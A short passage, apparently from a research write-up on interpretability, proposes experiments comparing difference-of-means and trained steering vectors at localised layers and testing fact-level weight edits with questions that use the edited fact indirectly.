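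The comparison should also include vectors trained separately at each location. If edits at the located layers work better with difference-of-means vectors but not with trained ones, localisation is useful for finding places where the simpler vector works. If they work better with both, we have better evidence that the location itself matters. Methods that choose different layers for each input would also need the layer-swap test that Nelwan and Wicaksono used.

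To test weight editing, we would use facts instead of behaviours and match the methods on specificity instead of steering strength. The test should include questions that use the edited fact indirectly, as the Dallas prompt does, because single-layer edits can already score close to 100% on the edited prompt itself.
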